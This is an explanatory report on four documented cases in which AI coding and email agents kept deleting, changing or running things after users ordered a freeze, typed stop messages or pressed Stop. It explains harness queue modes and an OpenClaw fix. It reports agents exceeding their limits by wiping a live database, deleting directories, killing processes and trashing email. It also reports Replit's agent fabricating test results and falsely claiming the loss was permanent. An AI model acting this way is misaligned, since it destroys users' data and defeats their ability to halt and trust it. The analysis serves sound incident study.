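# Documented cases of AI agents that kept deleting, changing or sending after users tried to stop them

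## How an agent works through a task and where a stop can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands to software tools, reading the results and issuing more commands. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run programs on a developer's machine. Personal-assistant agents such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps, handle email and similar tasks. Since 2025, users of both kinds of agent have reported that an agent kept deleting, changing or sending things after they tried to stop it.

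In a widely shared report from February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, described asking OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She had added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026), but the agent began deleting anyway. Her screenshots show her typing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. By her account, it stopped only when she reached the computer and "killed all the processes on the host" (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*). Understanding this sequence requires some knowledge of the systems between her phone and her mailbox.

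### One run, step by step

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, collects the user's messages, assembles the text that the model receives, executes the commands in the model's output and controls when the model runs again. Claude Code is one such harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's input.

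*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works through a task. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, then sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, which is a single command such as a shell command or an email action. The harness executes the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user without requesting another tool call. Control then returns to the user.

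Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a single user request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", leads to four rounds. In the first, the model issues a call to run the test suite, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. In the second, the model issues calls to read two files. In the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in plain text. Bigger jobs chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says there can be hundreds. Anthropic's kit for building agents sets no default limit on rounds or spending.

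Bolin uses "turn" for the whole sequence from request to closing reply, while Anthropic's page uses it for a single round. The term "run", from OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, avoids this confusion. A run is everything an agent does in response to one request, often many model calls and tool calls, until it returns control to the user.

While a command executes, the model that issued it is typically not running, so it cannot read a new chat message. The harness has to add the message to the text of the next model call. It usually does this at the model boundary, which is the point after a batch of tool calls ends and before the harness calls the model again.

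The model also keeps no memory between calls. In Codex, the harness resends the conversation with each call, so the prompt grows with every command and output. The amount of text a model can take into account at one time is called its context window, and a long run can fill it. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces older conversation with a summary so that the rest fits. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation.

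### Four places where a stop can act

A user's message first reaches the harness. OpenClaw's *Messages* says that its harness assigns each new message to a conversation and can queue it if a run is active there. The harness also keeps the text meant for the model separate from the raw text that it searches for commands to the harness itself. For a stop to work at this stage, the message has to arrive, be assigned to the right conversation, and then either count as an abort command or reach the model in time. Depending on the queue mode, the setting that determines what happens to messages that arrive during a run, the harness may hold the message until the run has ended and can no longer be stopped.

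A stop can next reach the agent through the text the model sees at its next call. The May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Steering queue* says that after the model issues tool calls, the harness executes the whole batch, then appends all waiting messages as user messages before calling the model again. For the model to see an order to stop, the batch therefore has to end and the order has to be in the text, whether the user typed it ten seconds ago or an hour ago. A later edition of *Steering queue* says the harness can skip the rest of a batch if it is executing commands one at a time and a message is waiting, but not if it launched them together. The same edition cautions that a message appearing on screen "does not mean the active runtime has consumed it".

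The model then chooses its next step. For the stop order to work, the model's reply must contain no further destructive tool call, but no mechanism guarantees this. The word "stop" is part of the input, along with the original task, the plan so far and the output of the last command, and the model may weigh it badly.

The harness can block a tool call before it executes, using permission rules or hooks, which are small pieces of code that inspect each call. Anthropic says that when a call is blocked in Claude Code, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, so one blocked call does not necessarily end the run. The simplest check is a person who approves each command. Users give up that check when they switch on auto-run, which lets the agent execute commands without asking each time.

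The last part is the operating-system process that executes a command. Once launched, a deletion script can keep running even if nothing calls the model again. Stopping an in-flight command, one that has started but not finished, means ending its process. The harness must know which process to end and be able to kill it, and the process must not have already passed its work to something beyond reach, such as a background job or a remote server. Interrupting a model call also takes engineering. Nous Research's *Agent loop*, which documents an agent called Hermes, explains that Hermes's harness wraps model calls so that a user can interrupt them.

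Each of these places suggests a different explanation for why an agent kept going. The message may never have reached the model, or the instruction may have dropped out of the text the model was working from. The model may have read the instruction and continued anyway, or the work may have reached a point where it could no longer be interrupted.

### Three ways of trying to stop an agent

A freeze is an instruction, given in advance, to change nothing until the user says so. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" was one. A freeze holds only if the instruction is in the text the model receives at every call and the model chooses to comply each time, so a single lapse in a run of two hundred tool calls is enough to break it.

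In plan mode, the agent is meant to read and propose changes but make none. Unlike a freeze typed into the chat, plan mode is a setting of the harness, which can enforce part of it. Anthropic's kit, for instance, never automatically approves file edits in plan mode.

A stop message is an ordinary chat message, typed during the run, that tells the agent to stop. It needs more steps to take effect than a freeze does. The harness must accept it and pass it on, the current batch of commands must end, and the model must read it and comply. Until all of this happens, the agent continues as if the user had typed nothing.

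A Stop button or an abort command works differently, because the harness ends the run without relying on the model's judgement. Whether the stop succeeds depends on whether the harness recognises the input and can end the processes it has started.

Codex's interface for other programs keeps these paths separate. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists one request, `turn/steer`, that appends the user's text to a run in progress, and another, `turn/interrupt`, that asks for the run to be cancelled, after which it ends with the status "interrupted". Stopping commands left running in background terminals requires a third request. OpenClaw's documentation makes the same distinction. A natural-language request to stop work "does not confirm that the active turn stopped", while authorised stop commands go through a separate cancellation path and report what happened.

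Whether a user's message interrupts a coding agent can depend on a key, button or setting. In Claude Code, pressing Enter during a run queues the message "instead of interrupting the turn", while Esc interrupts, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. In Augment Code, another coding agent, Enter holds the message until the agent is idle, while Cmd or Ctrl with Enter sends it at once and interrupts the work, according to the company's *Message Queue*. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, offers the choice in a settings menu. A reply in the forum thread *1.4 Queueing Bug* explains that "Send" waits for a suitable moment, such as the end of a file edit, while "Stop & send" halts the agent even halfway through changing a file. Replit, a platform for building software in the browser, passes a follow-up message into the work under way by default, according to its *Steer or queue follow-up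 messages*. The control that interrupts the work is separate, in the status bar, according to Replit's own *Message Queue*.

Depending on the product and its settings, typing STOP and pressing Enter will halt the agent at once, add the message to the input for the next model call, or queue it until the agent has finished. The text box looks the same in each case. People are also used to messaging other people, where a message that appears on the screen has gone through and "stop" in capitals needs no special syntax. On a phone, commands and ordinary messages look even more alike, because a command such as OpenClaw's `/stop` is also a line of text in the same conversation. The harness tells them apart by parsing the line, which the user cannot see happening.

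### Why it began and why it did not end

Press reports of these incidents tend to conflate two questions: why the agent began the unwanted work, and why it did not stop when told to. Yue's explanation addresses only the first. She said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". If she is right, the model went ahead with deletions because the instruction to wait was no longer in the text it was given.

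Compaction does not explain why the agent continued during the three minutes in which she typed. "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" were minutes old at most, and compaction works on older material. Anthropic describes its own version as keeping the most recent exchanges intact. OpenClaw's may differ in detail, but it is unlikely to have removed a minute-old order.

The retellings mostly leave this out. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, presents the ignored commands and compaction as parts of one story. *When OpenClaw cleans your email inbox, and you cannot stop it* directly addresses why the agent ignored the researcher and offers context compaction as the best explanation.

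The reasons an agent started and the reasons it did not stop can overlap. A model that has lost the freeze instruction also has less context for interpreting a bare "Do not do that". A harness may also reject messages during compaction. According to OpenClaw's May edition, for example, Codex rejects mid-run messages during a compaction that the user started manually. But each such link needs its own evidence, beyond an explanation of why the agent started.

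### Which cases count

This distinction means a case qualifies only if destructive work took place after the user tried to stop the agent. Any of the three ways of stopping counts as an attempt. A freeze counts even if the user declared it before anything went wrong, because it is an order not to act, but a general request to be careful does not, because it leaves the agent free to act. The destructive work may be new tool calls or a single command that was already running when the user objected and kept deleting.

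Cases in which an agent deleted a disk before anyone objected are excluded, however bad the damage. They can help explain why agents begin destructive work and what permissions agents should have, but they provide no evidence about stopping because nobody had tried to stop the agent. Whether a case belongs here therefore depends on the order of events, and an incident report without timestamps, logs or screenshots to establish that order is hard to use even when the loss is certain.

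## The reported cases and how far each record can be trusted

Four cases between July 2025 and June 2026 meet this test, at least by the users' accounts, but the evidence varies in strength. In one, the chief executive of the agent's provider publicly confirmed the deletion. In another, almost every detail comes from a report the agent wrote about its own session. The evidence for the third is a user's screenshot, and the evidence for the fourth is a forum complaint whose log references the vendor looked up.

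### Replit, July 2025: the deletion of a live database

Jason Lemkin is a venture capitalist and the founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who start business-software companies. In July 2025 he began building an app for that community on Replit. He described what he wanted, and Replit's agent wrote all the code and did part of the testing. He reported on the project almost daily on X, numbering the days, and most of the evidence about the case comes from those posts and the screenshots he attached.

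On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the app's production database, the live one holding real data. The agent's messages listed its contents as 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, and SaaStr's *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account by Lemkin's own company, repeats both figures. According to the agent's explanation, which appears in PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, some database queries had come back empty, and the agent then ran, without asking, a command that dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) identifies it as a database push command. SaaStr explains that the command could reach live data because Replit apps then used a single database for both testing and real use.

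Lemkin was apparently not watching when the agent deleted his database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post of his that begins "If @Replit deleted my database between my last session and now". *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes him as writing that he found out when his batch processing failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. So there is no sign that anyone typed "stop" or pressed a button while the deletion was under way. The case qualifies only because of the freeze, so it matters what Lemkin had ordered and how often.

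Press accounts disagree about the day of the deletion. Gil's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* puts it on day 8 of the project, and Athrappully puts it on day 9. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates day 4 to 13 July and day 8 to 17 July. Lemkin's post of 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, is headed "Day 9" but describes the day before. He wrote that by the end of that day they had rewritten the app's core pages, and that the agent then deleted the database. The deletion therefore happened on 17 July or in the night that followed, and he made it public on day 9. Rebholz (2025) summarised the posts day by day in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, and together these accounts give the following order.

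| Date in July 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Lemkin starts building the app | Rebholz |
| 13 July (day 4) | The agent adds invented people to the database and overwrites data without asking | Rebholz; Gil |
| 16 July (day 7) | The agent's messages concede that it made up test results | Rebholz |
| 17 July (day 8) | Lemkin complains of fake data and fake reports; that day or night, the agent deletes the database | TechTarget; LatestLY |
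| 18 July (day 9) | Lemkin posts about the deletion | LatestLY |
| 19 July | Lemkin posts that a rollback worked after all | The Register |
| 20 July | Replit's chief executive responds; Lemkin reports another breach of the freeze | Athrappully; The Register |

The agent's messages are the clearest evidence of how the freeze was worded. In one that Hackaday quotes, the agent wrote that it had violated a directive in replit.md, a project file that held Lemkin's standing instructions. The directive read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and another line required the agent to "always show ALL proposed changes before implementing". These rules let the agent make changes that Lemkin had seen and approved, which would explain how work on the core pages could continue during 17 July in a project that was supposedly frozen. Lemkin may also have declared a separate, stricter freeze once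 the pages were finished, but the posts quoted in the press don't settle this. The deletion breached either version, because by its own account the agent ran the command without asking him.

The evidence for the phrase "code and action freeze", which several retellings use, is weaker. In Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin uses it after the event, when he asks the agent whether it deleted the database during such a freeze, and the agent repeats it in its reply. Language models readily repeat the wording of a question, so the reply is poor evidence of what Lemkin had typed before the deletion. In other messages, the agent calls it a "code lock" and a "protection freeze".

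How often he declared it is harder to pin down. His post of 18 July describes the agent as "constantly ignoring code freezes", in the plural, and a second post that day has it going rogue "again" during one. The deletion was therefore not the first breach, by his account. The agent's messages also mention "multiple code freeze directives". Many articles give a more exact number, eleven warnings in capital letters, but they attach it to different things:

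- The Register quotes a LinkedIn video in which Lemkin says he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". The quotation follows a passage about a database full of fictional people.
- Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) quotes the same video and connects the eleven warnings with changes to the code that Lemkin had not requested.
- SaaStr connects them with the freeze.

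SaaStr is Lemkin's own company, so its version deserves some weight, but it also makes the neatest story, and none of the three versions reproduces the eleven messages. It is safe to say that Lemkin gave the order repeatedly and in writing, and that he recalls telling the agent eleven times not to do something.

The dates do not support the common suggestion that the agent filled the empty database with fictional people to hide the deletion. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in its incident monitor, says the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error", but Rebholz and Gil both place the first invented people on day 4, four days before the deletion. When Lemkin complained on 17 July about fake data and fake reports, he described them as covering up "bugs and issues". The figure of 4,000 fictional people comes from the LinkedIn video,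 and neither The Register nor Cybernews dates those records. In the posts that Athrappully quotes, Lemkin did accuse the agent of hiding the deletion itself, along with failures in the unit tests, which are small automated checks of the code.

Lemkin went back to using Replit on 19 July and tried another freeze the next day. He posted that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit, then added that the agent had violated the freeze again "seconds after I posted this". The Register and Cybernews both quote this post, but neither describes what the agent changed or whether it did any damage. Lemkin gave no supporting evidence for this second breach in the post, though he reported it within moments of the event and had no obvious reason to invent it.

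Replit's admission makes this the best-documented of the four cases. On 20 July its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database" and called this "unacceptable". He promised a refund and a postmortem to determine "exactly what happened". The admission confirms that the agent deleted live data, but not that a code freeze was in force. Masad also wrote that the company had heard "the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear", which acknowledges Lemkin's complaint about freezes in general but does not confirm that the agent had this particular order in its context when it ran the command.

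Without the admission, the case would rest mostly on the agent's statements about itself, and several of those were wrong. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months" of work, but Lemkin had started the project about a week earlier. It also wrote that the data was permanently gone and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them. The figures of 1,206 and 1,196 also come from the agent. They are probably about right, since Lemkin's company, SaaStr, adopted them and would have known roughly how many records it held.

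The press repeated some of the errors and has not corrected them. Hackaday's 23 July article reported that everything was lost and could not be rolled back, although Lemkin had posted four days earlier that the rollback had worked. The text of the OECD entry, which a language model generated, describes "permanent data loss". The loss was temporary, but it caused some days of disruption.

### Cursor, December 2025: two test machines and "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING"

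On 8 December 2025, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, was working over a remote connection on a system that ran automated tests on two machines. The user described the session in a Cursor forum thread titled *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025). The post opens with a few angry lines from the user, but most of it is an incident report that the user had told the agent to write. The user said the agent had done "a decent job" of it.

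According to that report, the user first asked for a dashboard feature showing the status of the second machine, and the agent added it. The user then pointed out that the dashboard wrongly listed two test runs as "in progress". The agent assumed some log directories were stale and removed them with `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The directories were tracked in git, which records versions of a project's files, and about 70 files now showed up as deleted. The agent then deleted the same directories on the other machine.

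Its repairs made things worse. It created new commits, which are saved snapshots of the project, but failed to upload them, so the local and shared copies diverged. It also started the test program several times on both machines, and the duplicates interfered with each other.

The user then wrote "get everything into the correct state to run and DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction but immediately ran `pkill`, which ends processes by name, and tried to start other processes. The user responded with profanity, but the agent continued. It ran destructive commands on the second machine, although the user had told it to touch only the first, and killed tests that were running there. Its further git operations made the copies of the project diverge more.

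Under the admission rule, the killed processes and the further changes to the repository count as a failure to stop because they came after the user's "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The `rm -rf` deletions are the most striking part of the story, but they came before the user objected, so they count only if another restriction was already in force.

Even that instruction is somewhat ambiguous. The first half was to put everything into the correct state, which an agent with a remote connection can do only by running commands. "Run" in the second half might then refer to the tests, and an agent that killed duplicate test processes could arguably have been carrying out the first half. But no reading of the instruction allows the agent to start processes. The ambiguity also doesn't excuse the commands on the second machine, if the report is right that the user had explicitly excluded it.

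The earlier deletions may also have broken a restriction, because the user wrote that most of the damage happened while Cursor was in plan mode. The agent's report quotes the text that Cursor gives the model in this mode, which says that it "MUST NOT make any edits or run any non-readonly tools" until it gets an explicit instruction. The report describes this text as visible in every response, but its closing lines give the session context as "Cursor IDE agent mode", the ordinary mode in which the agent may act. That could be loose wording, or the session could have changed modes. A Cursor staff member's reply mentions an earlier thread in which a user complained that plan mode had switched to agent mode without any input. The report does not record which mode was active at each step, so readers cannot tell from it whether the deletions broke a restriction.

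The losses were smaller than the thread's title suggests. On the first machine, git restored the files and the tests were running again by the end. On the second, 69 files still showed as deleted, the tests had stopped partway and did not resume, and the agent's report lists a "possible loss" of data from the tests in progress. The user also lost several hours.

The record is thin for such a detailed story. The agent's report lists phases but gives no clock times. It starts with the dashboard, while the user's introduction says the session began with a request for help with "hung processes on a remote machine". Both could be true of a long session, but readers can't check. The user also filed the bug under Cursor's command-line version, while the report places it in the desktop editor.

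A model writing such a report works from the conversation in its context window, so it can reproduce the user's words and the commands fairly well if they are still there. It is less reliable about why it did something, and a furious user who demands a confession tends to get one regardless of what happened. The quoted order and the list of commands therefore deserve more trust than the sections on root causes, in which the agent blames its own eagerness to help.

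The staff member called it "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" but was relying on the user's description and had not yet verified it. The same reply asked for the request IDs that would let Cursor find the session in its logs, a screenshot of a command running after "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and confirmation that the plan-mode indicator was on. The thread contains no answer from the user, and it closed automatically 22 days after the last reply.

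### OpenClaw, February 2026: an inbox and four messages

Summer Yue's case has the most precise timing of the four. She had used OpenClaw for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox" without problems, then pointed it at her real one. Her first post gives her instruction only as "confirm before acting". A later post gives a fuller version, which includes "don't action until I tell you to". That version is probably closer to what she typed, since it includes the task.

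The screenshot she published shows a chat on her phone. Willison attached a text description to his copy of the image, which lists the messages with their times and several of the agent's commands. In her first message, at 6:00 pm, she asked, "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing". Three orders to stop followed at one-minute intervals, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Counting from the first order rather than from her question, the screenshot shows the agent ignoring her for about two minutes. The actual period was longer because she still had to get to her computer.

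The commands appear in the chat with the label "Exec", short for "execute". One searches the inbox and returns up to twenty messages at a time. Others set variables that hold her account addresses. Several include comments, which are notes that explain a command and that the computer ignores. One comment describes a "Nuclear option" to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for messages on a list to keep. Another reads "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it", and a third "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Willison describes the agent continuing with such commands despite her requests, but he does not give a time for each one, so we cannot tell from his description which command followed which message.

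The number of messages the agent moved to the trash is uncertain. Yue wrote of watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" but gave no number in that post. "Deleted" is also a stronger word than the screenshot supports, because the "nuclear" command moves mail to the trash, where it remains for a while. The two public incident databases disagree. In AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent "attempted" to delete emails, which leaves open whether it deleted any. This is probably too cautious, since Yue described watching the deletion happen. In OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, which is labelled as AI-generated, the agent deleted "hundreds". That may be right, but the figure appears in neither the screenshot nor the posts that Willison reproduces.

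The date has a similar weakness. The AI Incident Database gives 23 February 2026, which is when she posted about the episode, not necessarily when it happened. The messages in the screenshot have clock times, but Willison's description mentions no day. The only clue to the day is the cut-off date in the agent's comment, which puts the episode after 15 February. The story sounds recent, so it most likely took place on the day of the posts or the evening before.

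PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real, but its reason for suspecting a hoax is weak. The writer found it odd that Yue had never tried the single word "stop", which another user on X said would have made OpenClaw abort its work. The screenshot shows that each of her orders did contain other words, but people under pressure rarely type the exact command a program recognises, especially if they do not know there is one. The story also embarrassed Yue, and a person inventing an incident would more likely choose a flattering one. PC Gamer describes her as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, and when someone on X asked whether she had made a rookie mistake, she agreed that she had.

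Still, the record comes from one person. It consists of a screenshot and her posts, with no log from the machine or list of the affected messages. The screenshot is strong evidence of what she wrote and when, and that the agent kept acting. We have only her word for anything the image does not show, including her view that the agent had lost the original instruction when its context was compacted.

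### Cursor, June 2026: changes after the Stop button

In the fourth case, unlike the others, the user pressed a control that the harness itself is supposed to act on. The complaint, *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, appeared on Cursor's forum. The post's date is uncertain, but it can't be earlier than 7 June 2026, when the user's version of Cursor was built.

The user reported that after a prompt is stopped, the agent "may start running again on its own" and modify, delete or rewrite files, sometimes committing the changes to the project's history. The user also reported that the agent recreated a file they had deleted by hand. It did so again after the user deleted the file a second time, and once more after the user archived the conversation.

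Only the first behaviour clearly meets the admission rule. Deleting an unwanted file by hand does not tell the agent to stop, and an agent whose task still includes that file may well write it again. Archiving the conversation is closer to a stop, because few people would expect an archived conversation to keep changing their files, but the thread does not establish that Cursor treats archiving as an instruction to end a run. The recreated file is still worth recording because it suggests that work continued after the user had good reason to think the conversation was over.

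This account is less detailed than the other cases. The user did not say what the original request was, which files changed, what the commits contained or how long after pressing Stop the changes appeared. The user described a pattern across "almost every recent thread" rather than a single incident, and wrote under the steps to reproduce that it happened every time. Nobody in the thread reported any permanent loss. The user's main complaint was that the product had become too frightening to open, even to copy the version number.

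The post was also part of a refund dispute. The user had an annual subscription that ran until 22 February 2027, and Cursor's support team had refused to refund the unused months. That gave the user a reason to describe the product as completely unusable. But the user also supplied two request IDs, which let Cursor check the sessions in its own logs, and someone inventing the story would have had little to gain from that.

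Cursor's staff checked the company's logs, but the results neither confirm nor refute the complaint. This is the only one of the four cases in which a vendor reported doing so. Both requests had "completed normally" on the company's side, which might mean that the agent finished its work without anyone stopping it, or that the user pressed Stop and the signal never reached the server. A staff member added that the logs do not record what happens on the user's machine, where files change and commits take place.

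The staff member did acknowledge that a command already running when the user presses Stop can continue until it finishes, and that "this pattern has come up in other reports too". This makes the user's account plausible, but it does not confirm that changes were made after a stop in these two sessions. Nor does it confirm the more serious part of the complaint, that the agent started new work by itself. The staff member asked for a screen recording, and the user replied that one was ready and would follow, but the thread does not contain it.

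### Why the cases cannot be turned into a rate

Incident databases are a poor guide to how common such failures are. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has an entry for each of the two famous cases. The Replit deletion is incident 1152, dated 18 July 2025, with five press reports, according to AI Incident Database's *Replit*. The case of Yue's inbox is incident 1542, with one report, and the database's editors created the entry on 18 June 2026, nearly four months after her posts. These report counts measure press attention. Much of the reporting on Replit goes back to the same thread by Lemkin, so the five articles are not five independent confirmations.

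The number of entries is also an unreliable count of events. The AI Incident Database treats an incident with the same causes, harms and system as an earlier one as a "variant" and groups it under the first entry. If the same agent ignored a hundred users in the same way, the database could show one incident. The OECD's monitor collects its material automatically from established news sources. Both Cursor cases began as complaints on a vendor's support forum, which the monitor is unlikely to include unless a journalist reports them.

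Fame also affected which cases became known. Lemkin was posting a daily diary to a large following, and his post about the deletion got almost 2.5 million views, according to Athrappully. Yue's job made her story more newsworthy. An unknown developer who lost an afternoon's work in the same way would have reached a forum at most. Successful stops are even less visible, because people rarely post about an agent that halted when told to. Without knowing how often users succeed in stopping an agent, we cannot tell whether these failures are rare or common.

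The forum threads suggest that there have been more failures than the press has covered. Cursor's staff referred to other reports in June 2026 and to a related plan-mode complaint in December 2025, and both users described the problem as recurring. But the staff's remarks don't establish how many reports there were or whether anyone verified them. In all four cases, the agents deleted data, changed files or killed processes. None of the cases involves an agent that kept sending messages to other people, where there may be no backup to restore from.

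## The view that the stop message never reached the model

On this view, the model in Summer Yue's OpenClaw did not defy her when she typed "Stop don't do anything", because it never received the message. The harness was still holding it while it kept executing deletions. The failure would then lie in the software that handles messages, and the episode would provide very little evidence about whether language models follow orders.

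OpenClaw's source code is public, so outsiders can check much of this. Yue's orders would have failed to reach the model during the run only if the harness didn't recognize them as abort commands and then held them until the run ended. The code makes it almost certain that the harness didn't recognize them. It probably held them too, but that depends on a setting on her machine that outsiders don't know.

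### Six words and a slash command

OpenClaw's harness recognises abort commands by comparing each incoming message with a list of phrases. When a message matches, the harness ends the run, discards the messages waiting in that conversation and stops any sub-agents (helper agents) that the run has started.

Before release 2026.2.24 (numbered for 24 February 2026), OpenClaw's list of stop phrases had six entries: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The command `/stop` also worked. The code trimmed spaces from both ends of a message, converted it to lower case and looked for an exact match. "STOP" therefore ended a run, but "Stop!", "please stop" and "stop it" did not. The old code appears as deleted lines in the patch that replaced it, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*.

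Some of this strictness was deliberate. One of the automated tests that the patch removed had required the harness to reject "stop please" as a request to stop.

None of Yue's four messages was on the list. The first was a question, which no sensible list would include. The other three were orders, but "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything" were not listed, and "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match because it had an extra word.

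OpenClaw's code confirms the reply on X that a bare "stop" would have aborted the run. PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* (2026) quotes the reply without identifying its author, who may or may not have been an OpenClaw maintainer. The same person suggested repeating "stop" if several tasks were queued, but a single `/stop` also clears the queue, according to OpenClaw's documentation.

The documentation already listed all six words, but nothing in Yue's weeks with the toy inbox had given her a reason to look them up.

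### Where an unrecognised message went

Missing the abort list does not by itself keep a message from the model. The harness treats the message as ordinary chat, and the queue mode determines what happens next. The edition of OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026) dated 3 January describes four main modes:

- In `collect` mode, the harness holds every message that arrives during a run and combines them into a single prompt once the run has ended.
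- `followup` also holds messages until the end of the run, but does not combine them.
- `steer` adds the message to the run in progress, at the next gap between tool calls. If the run cannot take it, the harness falls back to `followup`.
- `interrupt` aborts the run whatever the message says, then starts a new run with the newest message.

A hybrid called `steer-backlog` adds the message to the current run and also keeps it for a later one.

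The default was `collect` on every channel. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), part of a project derived from OpenClaw, preserves an edition dated 16 January that gives the same default and names WhatsApp among the channels it covers. Willison describes the conversation in Yue's screenshot as being in WhatsApp or a similar app. OpenClaw did not change the default until the end of April, so a user who had never changed the setting was almost certainly on `collect` in February.

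Suppose Yue was such a user. The harness queues her question at 6:00 pm and her three orders over the next three minutes. The run continues to call the model, but none of the prompts includes anything she has typed since the run began. If the run had ended by itself, the harness would then have sent the model all four messages in one prompt, too late to stop anything.

She ended the run by reaching the computer and killing the processes. The January documentation describes the queue as "in-process", so the waiting messages existed only in the running program's memory. Killing the program probably destroyed them, in which case the model never received her orders.

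A typing indicator on her phone may have led her to think that the model had received her order. According to the same documentation, the harness turns on the indicator as soon as it queues a message, on channels that support one, so that the "user experience is unchanged while we wait our turn".

The screenshot also includes a question from her, and Willison's description mentions no reply to it. A model might ignore an order to stop in order to finish its task, but it has no comparable reason to ignore a harmless question about what it is doing, and models normally answer such questions. The lack of a reply to any of the four messages makes it seem more likely that the model never received them than that it ignored the orders. This isn't conclusive, because a model can make a long series of tool calls without writing any text to the user, and a short description of an image might leave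 out a short reply.

The other modes fit less well. Under `interrupt`, the question alone would have ended the run at 6:00 pm, and the agent would have had to start deleting again in response to being asked what was going on. `Steer` is still possible, but in that mode the model would have received the messages at the next model boundary, and this explanation would be wrong.

### An invented run under each mode

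An invented example shows how much the mode matters. An agent is clearing an inbox with ten commands run in sequence. Each takes 30 seconds and moves 20 emails to the trash, so the whole run trashes 200 emails in five minutes, ignoring the time the model takes between commands. The user types a stop order 65 seconds into the run. By then the agent has finished two commands and trashed 40 emails, and the third command has been running for five seconds.

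| How the harness handles the order | Commands executed | Emails trashed |
|---|---|---|
| Holds it until the run ends (`collect` or `followup`) | All ten | 200 |
| Shows it to the model at the next model boundary (`steer`), and the model complies | Three | 60 |
| Ends the run but lets the third command finish | Three | 60 |
| Ends the run and kills the third command | Two, and part of the third | Between 40 and 60 |

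The range in the last row depends on how the third command trashes its 20 emails. If it works at an even pace, it has trashed about three when the harness kills it, for a total of 43. If it sends the mail provider one request covering all 20, they may all be in the trash by then.

Under `collect`, it makes no difference when the user objects. An order typed after five seconds would save 180 emails under `steer` and none under `collect`. Repeating the order does not help either, because the harness only adds each repetition to the queue. The user cannot distinguish this from an agent that receives every order and ignores it.

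The 60 in the `steer` row depends on the model requesting its commands one at a time. If it had requested all ten in a single reply, to be executed in order, all 200 emails would be deleted under OpenClaw's May 2026 rule, which requires the whole batch to finish before the model receives the stop message. The January rules and the current ones let the harness skip the rest of the batch, so the figure would still be 60.

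### The repair

OpenClaw's maintainers changed the abort list within about two days of Yue's post. Their first patch extended it from six entries to twenty, adding phrases such as "stop openclaw", "please stop", "stop the agent" and "stop don't do anything". The new code also ignores punctuation at the end of a message and treats curly apostrophes, which phones often insert, as straight ones.

The maintainers were almost certainly working from Yue's screenshot. "Stop don't do anything" matches her second order word for word, including the missing comma, and few people would think of that phrase if they were writing a list of stop commands from scratch. The tests in the patch also include "STOP OPENCLAW" in capitals.

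The maintainers did not adopt everything in it at first. The tests in the first patch required the harness to keep rejecting "do not do that", which was Yue's first order. A later OpenClaw commit, *docs(changelog): move stop-signal expansion to changes*, still omits that phrase from its description of the patch. It also moves the changelog entry from fixes to changes, which suggests that the maintainers saw the old matching as a design they had revised, not as a bug.

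The notes for release 2026.2.24 list "do not do that" as a stop trigger if it is the exact message, along with stop words in nine other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). Until then, typing "arrête" in French would not have triggered a stop, just as Yue's message had not. The notes attribute the work to pull request 25103, a proposed change that other developers can review before it is added to the code, and credit two contributors, steipete and vincentkoc. On 25 February, the OpenClaw Newsletter (2026), a digest of activity around the project, covered Yue's inbox and the new stop phrases in the same issue.

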